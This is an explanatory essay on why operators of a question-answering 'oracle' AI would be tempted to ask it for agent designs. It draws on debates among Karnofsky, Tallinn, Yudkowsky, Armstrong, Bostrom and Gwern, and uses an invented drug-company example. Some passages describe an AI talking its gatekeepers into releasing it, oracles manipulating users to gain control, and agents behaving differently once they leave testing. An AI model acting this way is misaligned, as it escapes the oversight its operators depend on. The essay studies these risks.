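# Why an oracle's value tempts its operators to ask for agent designs

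## What an oracle is and the argument about its operators

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. The idea appeals to those who expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans and doubt that anyone knows how to give such a machine safe goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles in *Thinking inside the box* for roughly that reason. Making a superintelligent system safe in general had turned out harder than expected, and a system that only answers questions looked like a narrower problem, though they found considerable challenges there too.

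Most researchers who study oracles have asked whether people could trust and contain the machine. A different argument concerns the operator, meaning the person, company or state that chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. An operator can ask an oracle how to build a system that acts. If such a system would bring more money or power, and rivals are in the same position, somebody will probably ask eventually. Once they have the answer, the safety that came from building only an oracle will be lost.

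The argument dates back to at least 2005, when Michael Wilson wrote on the SL4 mailing list that he thought an oracle would be much easier to build safely than the alternatives under discussion there. He still thought it hopelessly naive to make one generally available, because there would be only a short time "before some fool asks one how to build a seed AI" (an AI that can improve its own design). He preferred that a few cautious researchers build and use an oracle in secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose proposal Wilson was criticising, accepted part of this. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that people with access to an oracle would be "in a very powerful position" and that somebody would have to limit the right to ask. But he also pointed out that a person unwise enough to ask an oracle how to build a seed AI would presumably try to build one directly if they had no oracle.

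### Tools and agents

The clearest account of the difference between answering and acting comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 review by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The institute was a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI, and Karnofsky complained that its staff assumed a very intelligent machine would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. The software scores several routes by things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but it does not try to get the user to the destination. The user can follow the route, change the settings to see another, or ignore it.

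Karnofsky then wrote the contrast out as two short instruction sets. Both begin with the same step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing body of data D.

They differ in the second:

2. (tool) Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what A would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.

2. (agent) Execute A.

A tool AI works out options and displays them for a person to use, but does not carry them out. An oracle is a tool AI that does this in reply to questions. An agent chooses and carries out actions, and the agents that matter here pursue a goal over many steps. They execute A, observe what happened, add the observation to D, and calculate again. A car that computed the Google Maps route and then drove it, replanning at each junction, would be an agent in this sense.

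Karnofsky meant the contrast to be reassuring. He thought nearly all existing software let programmers separate the calculating from the executing and leave the executing out. But another programmer can then add the instruction to execute without changing the calculation, which is presumably the hard part. Watson, the IBM question-answering system and one of Karnofsky's own examples, can list its candidate answers with a score for each, but on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* it ran in what he called "agent mode" and gave the answers itself.

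He also insisted that his tool was different from the "Oracle AI" of the existing literature. As he read them, writers on oracles had in mind either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent with goals so carefully designed that it wanted to be helpful. A tool in his sense wants nothing. This difference matters a good deal to anyone who worries about what the machine might do, but much less to the argument about operators, since a useful answer is equally useful whether or not the system wants anything.

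### Bostrom's kinds of system

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sorted possible superintelligent systems into four kinds, which he called castes:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out, and waits for the next command.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives.
- A tool is a system that its makers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour.

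Genies and sovereigns are both agents, but oracles and tools are harder to classify. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie in its entry *Oracle*. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on Bostrom's book, observed in *Superintelligence 15* that an oracle might be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Bostrom also reserved the word "oracle" for systems that are superintelligent across all domains, though he allowed that a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle for arithmetic. Journalists have used the terms more loosely. Quillette (2024) called ChatGPT an oracle, and called the custom versions that OpenAI released a year later genies because users could link them to actions.

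Bostrom said that each kind could largely do the work of the others. An operator who only commands a genie to answer questions has, in effect, an oracle. An operator who has an oracle can ask for the easiest way to get something done, and the oracle could reply with step-by-step instructions or "even output the source code for a genie". He therefore thought the kinds differed in the precautions people could take with them, not in what they would ultimately let people do. People can box an oracle by sealing it off from the world except for a narrow channel of text. A genie is harder to box, and people cannot box a sovereign.

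Bostrom thought the oracle would be the safest design and the sovereign the least safe if the machine were the only danger, but he also considered the people who would control it. An oracle that works as intended is still "a source of immense power", and it could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The operator might have no right to that power, might become corrupt, or might be foolish, and Bostrom credited the oracle with only limited protection against foolish use. A sovereign could offer better protection, since its builders might design it to give nobody special influence and to resist anyone who tried to change its aims.

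Grace drew a research question from this. If people can use each kind of system to make the others, how stable are the kinds, and which would win out if several were available for the same jobs? The argument about operators gives one answer, which is pessimistic for oracles.

### An oracle that works as intended

This argument is easily confused with a more familiar worry, that the oracle itself will deceive people or get out. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is mainly about that worry. An oracle can't act physically, but a superintelligent one might talk its keepers into releasing it. As evidence, Armstrong cited a role-play run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky played the boxed AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who would earn ten dollars for keeping him in. The gatekeeper let him out in three games out of five. Armstrong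 gave only half a sentence to the other danger, that owners might use an oracle selfishly or destructively.

The argument about operators builds on that half-sentence. It assumes an oracle that stays contained and answers truthfully to the best of its ability, without trying to steer the person asking. Nobody knows how to guarantee either property in a superintelligent system. But even if the defenders of oracles achieved everything they hope to on the technical side, there would still be danger in what people ask and what they do with the answers.

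Armstrong argued that a safe oracle should be far easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, because groups who disagree about nearly everything could still agree on what a safe oracle is, namely that it stays in its box and answers accurately. He wrote that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi does not matter to the specification. This helps the engineers, but it also means that an oracle that meets the specification would answer Hitler as accurately as it would answer Gandhi. Yudkowsky expressed a similar unease in *Dreams of Friendliness* about people using powers that no human could have invented in the service of merely human strategies.

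Truthfulness and containment also apply only to the oracle. Suppose an operator asks for and gets an agent design, meaning an answer from which the operator can build an agent, such as code, a training method or an architecture. The resulting agent was never contained, and it has whatever goals the design and the operator gave it, which may not be the goals the operator had in mind. Bostrom warned that a user who builds what an oracle describes can end up with something that fits the wording of the request but defeats its purpose, just as if the AI had carried out the plan itself. This can happen even if the oracle never lies, because it can give an accurate answer to a badly framed question.

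### The premises

With that assumption in place, the argument has five premises.

1. **A very capable oracle is useful to its operator.** Bostrom's example in 2005 was asking for drugs to cure cancer. An operator could as easily ask for a profitable product or a military plan.
2. **An agent built with the oracle's help would be more useful to the operator than the oracle alone.** Someone has to read an oracle's answers, judge them and carry them out. With an agent, most of that work goes away.
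3. **The oracle can supply the design.** An oracle good enough to be worth having would be good at software and machine learning too, and so could answer questions about how to build an agent.
4. **Rivals face the same choice.** An operator who keeps to question-answering has to expect that others may not, and stands to lose ground to them.
5. **Nothing reliable stops the question.** No law, agreement, habit of caution or feature of the oracle can be counted on to keep every operator from asking for an agent design, or from building on the answer.

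The conclusion is that an arrangement in which people have oracles and no agents is unstable. When one operator builds an agent, the others gain a reason to do the same, so a single departure tends to spread. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium". The arrangement is not necessarily doomed, but to maintain it, operators would have to keep to question-answering even when they could build agents.

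The first three premises give a single operator a motive and a means to get an agent design, and they would apply even to an operator with no competitors, who might simply want more done. The fourth adds pressure on operators who would rather not. The second and fourth together make up what people often call the competitiveness objection, that an oracle-only strategy fails because those who use agents will outperform those who do not. That objection applies to any cautious technology with a less cautious substitute. The third premise sets oracles apart because an oracle can itself produce the substitute, and a better oracle makes the substitute easier to get. If the third premise were false, an operator might want an agent just as badly but would have to find the design somewhere else.

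The first two premises are mainly economic and concern what operators gain, and by how much. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a present-day version of the second in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Bostrom did not find the second premise obvious. He guessed that the speed and convenience gained by cutting out the human intermediary would hardly be worth the loss of a secure box. Grace was less sure. She noted that people who must approve each step can be very slow, and that even a disadvantage that is small next to the value of avoiding catastrophe might be too large for a supervised system to compete with an autonomous one. The second premise is also partly technical, since a system that can act may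 become better at answering questions.

The third premise is technical. The oracle has to know the answer, and the operator has to be able to understand the design, pay for it and make it work.

The last two are political because they depend on how companies and states behave towards each other and on what anyone can enforce. The fourth also has an economic side when the rivals are firms, and the fifth has a technical one. Bostrom considered building an oracle that refuses to answer any question when it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences. But an operator who controls the oracle might remove that feature, and the problem would then be political again.

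The fifth premise is harder to deny than it looks, because asking for an agent design is not always misuse. Defenders of oracles counted such requests among the benefits. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that people could ask an oracle how best to proceed with "more ambitious AI", and Karnofsky expected a powerful tool to help people safely test goals that somebody would eventually plug into an agent. Banning these requests would therefore rule out one of the main uses cautious people had in mind for an oracle, and exempting cautious people from the ban would require someone to decide who qualifies.

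Karnofsky had heard the fourth premise before he published, from people who told him that developers would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He did not dispute this, but replied that a programmer in that much of a hurry would also ignore theories of safe AI design, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not describe those measures.

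## What an operator can ask for, and how the answer becomes an agent

An operator can get an agent from an oracle by asking for one outright, but also by asking for advice, for a better oracle, or for something unrelated to AI. These requests differ in what the operator must add before an agent exists, such as computing power, skilled staff, or access to bank accounts and machines.

Suppose a drug company owns an oracle and wants a treatment for a kidney disease. The company has a few software engineers, a laboratory where robots run routine tests, and contracts with outside firms that make compounds to order. The oracle answers truthfully, and nobody at the company means any harm.

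### Asking what to do next

The company's chemists would probably start by asking which experiment to run next. The oracle names a compound and a test, and the chemists run the test, type in the result and ask again. At first they check each answer against their own judgement. After some months of good answers, they mostly copy text from one screen to another, which an engineer could automate.

Such a program, called a wrapper, sends the question to the oracle, passes the answer to the laboratory robots as an instruction, adds the result to the oracle's data, and sends the question again. The oracle still only answers questions, but together with the wrapper it chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, so the combination is an agent.

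Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, argued about how hard this step would be, first by telephone and then for six weeks by email. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky described a very capable oracle that he called a Google Maps AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle more or less any intellectual task). His short program for it is close to the tool instructions in his 2012 review, but it separates predicting from scoring:

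*Report the action a, out of all possible actions, for which U(predict(a, D)) is highest.*

Here *predict* uses the data D to estimate what would happen if someone took action a, and U scores that outcome by how well it fits the user's request. Karnofsky thought only *predict* would need to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers.

Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn this program into an agent by adding a main loop that used the predictions to maximise some explicit goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn's example was a program that repeatedly asks the oracle which data packets to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky was not sure that a program limited to sending packets could necessarily achieve as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human, but he thought the arguments for expecting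 it to overpower people anyway were probably right.

His doubt was therefore about what the loop could reach. The loop itself is short, and most of the operator's work is in giving it access. The drug company's robots already take instructions from a computer, so the wrapper can run tests from the first day. It can't buy a new compound until the company permits it to by giving it an account and a spending limit, which requires no new invention.

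Karnofsky also doubted that people would want to take this step, writing that connecting a car to Google Maps so that the software drove it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later, Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory without human approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In his view, software requests human advice only when the advice is worth the trouble, and more often than not it isn't. Yudkowsky was right about the temptation, and developers have since built many wrappers around question-answering models.

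The wrapper's weak point is its goal. Tallinn spoke of a master program with a "measurable goal", but what an operator can measure often differs slightly from what the operator wants. The drug company can't measure every night whether it has cured anyone, so its engineer tells the wrapper to look for compounds that lower a certain marker in the blood. The oracle then truthfully names the compounds that lower the marker most, including some that do nothing for the kidney. A chemist who read each answer might notice this, but the wrapper would order more of the same. Tallinn warned Karnofsky that a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question could cause this kind of failure even when the oracle works perfectly.

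### Asking for a better oracle

At some point the oracle will fall short of what the company needs. Perhaps it predicts a compound's effects well in a dish but badly in a patient. The company can then ask it how to build a better oracle, and the answer might be changes to the code, a new training method, or a list of data to collect.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) recommends this as a remedy for oracles that are too weak. People ask the oracle for advice about a more powerful successor and make the changes themselves, so an oracle that can't modify itself can still be improved. Karnofsky imagined a more automatic version, in which a self-improvement process runs for a set number of rounds, or until it reaches a set level of intelligence, then stops and leaves behind a new tool AI.

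The operator has to supply the computing power to train the successor, engineers to make the changes, and a way to tell whether the successor is better. The drug company could hold back the results of its past trials and see which of the two oracles predicts them more accurately.

Tallinn thought a developer who did not worry about safety would find asking an oracle to improve its own code the most obvious request of all. Karnofsky was less sure. He said "Maybe" when asked whether an oracle could do this, and "Probably not" when asked whether it would be the first thing a developer tried. He expected the first very capable oracle to use a copy of the human method of prediction running on better hardware. Evolution had produced that method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which the oracle could not repeat. The oracle might therefore be able to design weapons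 and cure diseases but have no way to know whether a change to its own code was an improvement in every domain. He thought an operator with such an oracle would ask for the weapons and cures first.

Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with unsuitable materials, had selected for the survival of genes rather than good thinking, and had produced human cognition only recently, so there was probably a lot left to improve. He added that software teams are always short of programming talent and would be unlikely to leave such a talented programmer idle.

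Karnofsky's answer assumed that there is one method of prediction to copy, and Yudkowsky disputed this with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software to exploit it, not by running the ordinary human planning method for longer. An oracle meant to give better answers than humanity has managed so far would likewise have to do original computer science and write its own code. This supports the claim that a very useful oracle could also supply an agent design. Karnofsky doubted only that his oracle could improve on its own method of prediction. He did not claim that it would be unable to program, and an operator could build an agent around the existing method without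 improving it.

In June 2011, Karnofsky conceded that there was a substantial probability that such a system could improve its own method, and a substantial probability that it could not. He said he would bet that development teams would use it in every way that was clearly safe, "such as asking it for ways to improve itself and considering them". He didn't expect them to let it carry out the improvements with open-ended authority to act in the world.

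This request produces an oracle that is better at designing agents, rather than an agent, but the new oracle may lack the properties that made the original safe. We have assumed so far that the oracle answers truthfully, and its successor might not. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would be motivated to gain control over the world by manipulating their users through their answers. A training method that makes an oracle better at predicting clinical trials could also give it this motivation. The drug company's test on old trial results would not reveal the problem, because it only shows whether the successor gets known answers right, not how it will answer when nobody knows the truth.

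Some people hope that each generation can check the next. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a weak system that can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. The smarter one then oversees another, and so on until the limit is technology rather than the overseer. But small errors could add up. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving honesty, independently of the others, ten handovers would preserve it only about 60% of the time. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers AI systems that faithfully simulate a careful researcher. It suggests that ten copies with three months each could verify the competence of a copy that worked for six, and that errors need not compound if the copies are looking out for them. That may be so, but it assumes that the first copies are faithful and remain good enough to notice when later ones are not.

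### Asking for an agent

The company could also ask for a system that runs the whole search, picking compounds, ordering them, booking tests and changing its plans as results come in. The oracle would reply with an agent design, perhaps a program and a method for training it. A wrapper needs the oracle for every decision, so the company could stop the wrapper by switching the oracle off. An agent built from a design may not need the oracle, and anyone with a copy of the design can build another.

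The oracle can supply much of the skill the company lacks. An engineer who doesn't understand a step can ask about it, and can ask again when the program crashes. But the company still needs computing power, though the oracle might describe a design that needs less, and someone still has to approve the spending. A small firm could easily end up with a complete design it can't afford to build.

Byrnes hoped for a technical barrier here, thinking it would be harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. He admitted that the barrier was probably not that high and that its height was hard to judge. In 2022 he added a note saying the essay had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The bigger problem is that the operator can ask the oracle how to get past the barrier.

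Karnofsky and Tallinn never agreed on whether operators would ask an oracle to design an agent. Tallinn said that anyone who dismissed the Institute's work would have to show, among other things, that people were very unlikely to use an oracle to create a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought people would hold back if doing so was unsafe, and that an oracle good enough to design such a system would already be useful enough without that system. He thought this applied even to selfish operators. If he were greedy and had such an oracle, he wrote, he would have it plan how to take control of the world, and "the last thing" he would want was to let it modify itself beyond recognition and act on its own.

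This is a good argument about operators who want power for themselves. They have a reason not to build a machine that might take it away, provided they believe the danger is real. Karnofsky also assumed that such an operator would be at least a week ahead of everyone else and could win in that time. The drug company, by contrast, isn't trying to control the world, and the agent it wants would look to its managers like a better version of the scheduling software they already use.

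At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be an oracle, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the moment. Tallinn put the probability of all three claims being true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. These numbers are weak evidence about whether operators would ask for an agent, because Tallinn may have mostly doubted the other two claims.

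A design can fail harmlessly if the program doesn't run or the company can't pay to train it. A worse failure is an agent that works but pursues something slightly different from what the company meant. Suppose the company asked for an agent that gets a treatment approved as quickly as possible. The agent might find that hospitals with careless record-keeping report fewer side effects, and send the trials there.

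### Asking for something else

An operator may also get an agent without mentioning one. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) considers a tool AI that is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal using only its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social power. The best plans use those resources most effectively. The AI is itself one of the resources, and it may be far more effective than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes.

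The AI only has to rank plans for this to happen. It doesn't have to want anything, despite Armstrong's title. Suppose the best plan that people carry out themselves is worth P, the best plan that makes the AI an agent is worth Q, and the conversion subtracts C from that value. The AI will rank the agent plan first whenever Q − C is greater than P. In effect, Armstrong claims that this is true for many goals and that Q rises as the AI gets smarter.

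The plan need not say any of this openly. Armstrong suggested that a complicated plan might turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or copy its software into an agent design. It might also lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists dependence among the dangers of an oracle, alongside traps and social engineering. An inspector at a company that depends on the AI in this way would find no wrapper to delete, because employees consult the AI and act on its answers themselves.

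Suppose the drug company asks for the cheapest way to get an approved treatment within five years, and the oracle replies with a plan of 40 steps. Step 6 connects the oracle to the laboratory's scheduling system so that it can rearrange tests overnight. Step 11 has the purchasing department automatically approve the oracle's orders below a certain price. Each step comes with an accurate estimate of the time it saves. By step 11 the company has an agent, although it asked only for a kidney treatment. A commenter on Armstrong's post asks how to stop people from making a tool AI more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

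The operator has to add almost nothing except a willingness to follow the plan. The plan won't produce an agent if somebody reads step 6 and refuses. An honest oracle would help, because it would answer truthfully if the company asked whether the plan would turn it into an agent. But someone at the company has to think to ask, and then accept a different plan that costs more or takes longer.

Another commenter objected that a tool AI does nothing by default. If a person tells it to make a million paperclips and stop, it will not turn itself into an agent with a lasting goal of making paperclips, since such an agent would not stop. The reply was that telling an AI to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. The instruction ends the AI's calculation but doesn't limit what its hardware and software may do later, when people carry out the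 plan.

The reply is correct if "stop" refers to the calculation. The objection is stronger if the operator writes the limit into the goal itself, so that all activity has to end once the paperclips exist. An agent that ran forever would then break the instruction, but a temporary one wouldn't. The drug company's goal is finite too, since it wants one approved treatment, and an agent that worked on this for five years and then shut down would satisfy the request. So a finite task removes the reason for a permanent agent, and a small enough task also removes the reason for a temporary one, because creating the agent would take more work than it saved.

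The objector also pointed out, correctly, that Google Maps doesn't give people the route to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps can reply only with routes, and no route turns the software into a driver. This limit protects its users, and an instruction to stop has little to do with it. Anyone who asks an oracle narrow questions has the same protection. If the drug company asks which of 5,000 compounds binds most tightly to a protein, the answer is the name of a compound, and Armstrong's argument doesn't apply. The argument applies when the company asks for a plan, and an oracle that could only name compounds would be worth much less than one that could plan.

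Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than the earlier one he modelled it on. A commenter defending it adds that one can easily construct a toy case in which the tool AI's top plan is to become an agent, but that nobody yet knows how far such cases generalise. Armstrong probably overstates it with "almost any goal", but the argument only needs the inequality to hold for some common and valuable goals, and the drug company's goal is plausibly one of them.

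### Asking for a safe agent on purpose

Careless or greedy operators might ask an oracle for an agent, and careful ones might get one by accident. Byrnes suggested that people could also deliberately ask an oracle how to design a safe agent, and that even those who ultimately want a benevolent agent to run the world should support research on oracles for this reason.

Karnofsky thought that a powerful tool AI could help so much with designing a safe agent that any earlier theory of the subject would become irrelevant. This was mainly because he believed that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them along the way, and a tool AI would let people test an agent's goals first. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute launched an agent based on a theory, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument.

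Karnofsky set this out as a procedure in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. The procedure used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Karnofsky assumed that someone had found an efficient way to approximate it.

1. Write a program that works out the best policy for a given goal, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no way to carry it out.
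2. Run the program and examine the policy. If it looks destructive, adjust the goal and try again.
3. When the policy looks safe and desirable, carry it out by other means.
4. Repeat until the policies are reliably safe, "at which point more automation may be called for".

Under Karnofsky's procedure, people use the machine as a tool AI while they learn to trust it. In the last step, which is easy to overlook, they start to hand the work over to it, so even an operator who follows the procedure very carefully may end up with an agent.

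Yudkowsky replied that none of this would avoid the hard part. A machine that could answer the question "What AI should we build?" would be wonderful to have, but that was because building it was as hard as the whole problem of safe AI. He didn't see how anyone could write a program that would knowably give the right answer without already having that answer. AIXI, for example, predicts its sensor readings by adding up the predictions of an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. Hutter's equation can set it a goal about its own sensor readings but not about the outside world, so the first step of the procedure could not express the goal Karnofsky would want to test. Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI only because it was precise, and that developers regularly build usable displays for software whose inner workings nobody can read.

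The argument about operators assumes that the oracle answers truthfully and well, so Yudkowsky's doubts about building such a machine don't count against asking it. But operators might still not ask for a safe agent. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that AI companies already employ many human-level humans and assign only a small percentage of them to research on making AI safe. It asks why they would treat human-level machines differently. If they treated them the same way, most of their questions to an oracle would be about making systems more capable, and they would ask for a safe agent late or not at all.

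### Checking the design

An operator who asks for an agent design and gets one must then decide whether to trust it. Yudkowsky compared this with asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, when the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. He also imagined an oracle that outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, when people can't verify for themselves that the protein will even fold into the predicted shape.

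An operator who insists on plans that people can understand could still get a harmful answer. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a reader, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle predicts with 99.999% certainty that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the patient understood the prediction perfectly. A system that picks answers by how accurately people understand the result can rate such an answer very highly.

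Even listing a plan's effects requires knowing what people care about, because every plan has far too many consequences for anyone to read, and the AI has to choose which ones to mention. Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. If the AI doesn't know that people value their music, it may not list the loss as an effect.

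The drug company can partly deal with this by testing. It doesn't need to understand why a compound works, because it can test a small amount in cells, then in animals, and then in a few volunteers. But testing an agent design means running the agent. The company can do that in a simulated laboratory with no real money, and it should, but the agent's situation changes when it gets the real accounts. Unlike a pill, an agent might behave differently after passing its trials, either because it can tell that it has left the simulation or because it now has options that the simulation lacked.

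Some answers are much easier to check than others. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* points out that a proof of a mathematical conjecture would be much harder for an AI to fake than many other things a user might ask for. An operator could therefore ask the oracle for a design together with a proof that it is safe, and use an ordinary program to check the proof line by line.

That moves the problem to the statement being proved. Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a contributor to these debates, who feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in its formal definition of safety. Dai said that this still happens often in cryptography, after decades of practice. For example, a proof may treat encryption as pure mathematics, while a real computer leaks the secret key through the time it takes to do the calculation. Karnofsky used the warning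 against the Institute's plan to build a provably safe agent, but it applies equally to a proof from an oracle. The drug company could prove that its agent never spends more than a million dollars a month, but it would find it much harder to state, in a form that a program can check, that the agent never does anything the company would regret.

### What else the answer teaches

Suppose the checks go well, and the company has a design for an agent it is right to trust. Most of that design will describe how to predict, plan and act, because an agent that did these things badly would be of little use. The spending limits and requests for approval are added to those parts.

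Byrnes remarked that it would be "trivial" for a rogue employee to alter a restrained agent so that it stopped asking permission, and to switch off the code that held it back. He meant this as a reason to build only oracles, but it also counts against his own suggestion of asking an oracle for a safe agent, since the answer would give the operator the kind of system he was worried about. Even if the company never removes the restraints, a contractor with a copy of the design might do so after a few weeks of waiting for approvals.

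Some designs might tie the restraints so closely to the agent's abilities that removing the restraints would ruin the abilities too. Such a design would be much less useful to a careless reader, though somebody would have to check for this property too. An operator could also ask a narrower question, such as how to test whether an existing agent is safe, or how to prove that a given program keeps to a limit. The answers would give little help to anyone who didn't already have an agent. That includes the drug company, which would be no closer to a kidney treatment.

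## What an oracle loses when people must carry out its answers

The drug company wants a treatment, but an oracle can only give it information about treatments. People then have to turn that information into something a patient can take. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that buyers will prefer agents for this reason alone. Someone who asks which stock to buy for the next few microseconds wants to make money, and someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, preferably without driving. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs, but the economic argument doesn't depend on that.

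This is probably true of most purchases, but less so when people haven't decided what result they want. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs wants advice partly because she is still working out which risks she would rather live with. A manager who must answer for a decision also has a reason to see it before it takes effect. But most steps in a long project raise neither issue. The drug company's chemists don't care which of 5,000 compounds a robot tests on a given day, as long as the search succeeds.

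### The slowest step

Gwern's other economic point is that a human in the loop, who must approve or carry out each step, limits speed. If that person accounts for 50% of the time a trading program needs for each decision, a better program can eliminate only the other 50%, so the firm will never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. Gwern calls this a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading, where programs compete over fractions of a second.

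Computer architects call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it at a conference in 1967. If people take up a share *h* of the original time, and the machine's share of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As *s* grows without limit, S approaches 1/h. A human share of 50% therefore caps the speed-up at 2, and a share of 10% caps it at 10.

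An invented example shows how this affects an operator's incentives. One round of the drug company's search takes 100 hours. Computing what to try takes 40 of those hours, and the staff spend the other 60 checking the answer, ordering compounds and setting up tests. A perfect oracle that answered instantly would cut the round to 60 hours, making it 1.67 times as fast, and no further improvement to the oracle could shorten it.

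Now suppose an agent could do the staff's part in 6 hours. If the computers still needed their 40 hours, the agent would cut the round from 100 hours to 46, making it just over twice as fast. If the perfect oracle answered instantly, the agent would cut the round from 60 hours to 6, making it ten times as fast. The better the oracle gets, the greater the speedup its operator gains by taking people out of the process.

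Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. Similarly, the drug company could use a better oracle to get better answers. If its 60 hours of work went into compounds with a one in five chance of success instead of one in fifty, it would have ten times as many successes on average without working any faster. So an oracle can improve the company's results by far more than a factor of 1.67. But a rival with an agent could ask for the same better compounds and also test them sooner.

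How much supervision slows an AI down also depends on how often people have to step in. Grace noted in *Superintelligence 15* that checking in once a day might slow an AI very little if it did an enormous amount of work between checks. She also thought that there might be plenty of people to supervise a few AIs, but that supervisors could run short as more AIs were added. An operator therefore has some room to reduce supervision before removing it altogether, for example by having people approve a week's plan instead of each order.

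### Trading, chess and drones

Gwern gives three main examples of people losing their place in the loop, each showing a different drawback of keeping them there. In trading, the drawback is delay. Gwern says that no high-frequency firm could put many people in its loops and stay profitable, and that this made it hard for anyone to step in at Knight Capital, which lost heavily in 2012 when its trading software malfunctioned. Readers of *Superintelligence 15* argued about how to count such failures. One noted that automated trading systems had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, while human bankers with bad models of risk might have lost hundreds of billions. Another thought the fair comparison was with the old trading pits, where people shouted their orders and made frequent errors that were hard to see. This reader added that firms would stop using the systems if they lost money on net,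 which is reasonable if only the firms' own money is counted.

In chess, having people carry out a program's choices adds errors. Gwern describes how grandmasters in "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings for the program. However, chess suits machines unusually well, because the rules never change, the result is known within hours, and a mistake loses nothing more than a game.

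For military drones, the problem is staffing. Gwern says that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, that the work is turning those pilots into rubber stamps, and that the Pentagon is sliding towards fully autonomous weapons. This is the weakest of the three examples, because the claim about autonomous weapons is a forecast, supported mostly by press reports and policy papers up to 2019. A pilot shortage does create pressure towards autonomy, but an air force could also train more pilots or fly fewer drones.

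Gwern gives no figures for these cases, so they show how a person can become a burden but not how often. The drone case also raises a problem that the speed argument leaves out, which is that a person who approves nearly everything adds delay but little safety. Gwern compares such people to drivers who follow GPS directions until they lose the skill to notice a bad one. If the drug company's chemists reach that point, the company will be paying for their 60 hours and getting few corrections.

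### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Suppose the agent in the invented example now fails one time in five, while the staff always succeed. If the only consequence of a failure is that the agent must try again, it needs an average of 1.25 attempts, or 7.5 hours, per success, compared with 60 hours for the staff. The company should therefore accept many failures in exchange for the speed.

But a failure may also spoil samples, damage equipment or send the company after a useless compound. Call this extra loss *L*, measured in hours. On average the agent fails once for every four successes, so the total per success is 7.5 + L/4 hours. If L is greater than 210, this exceeds the staff's 60 hours, and the company does better to keep its staff, even though they take ten times as long over each attempt. The threshold rises quickly as the agent improves. If the agent failed only one time in a hundred,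 the loss from each failure would have to exceed 5,340 hours before the staff were the better choice.

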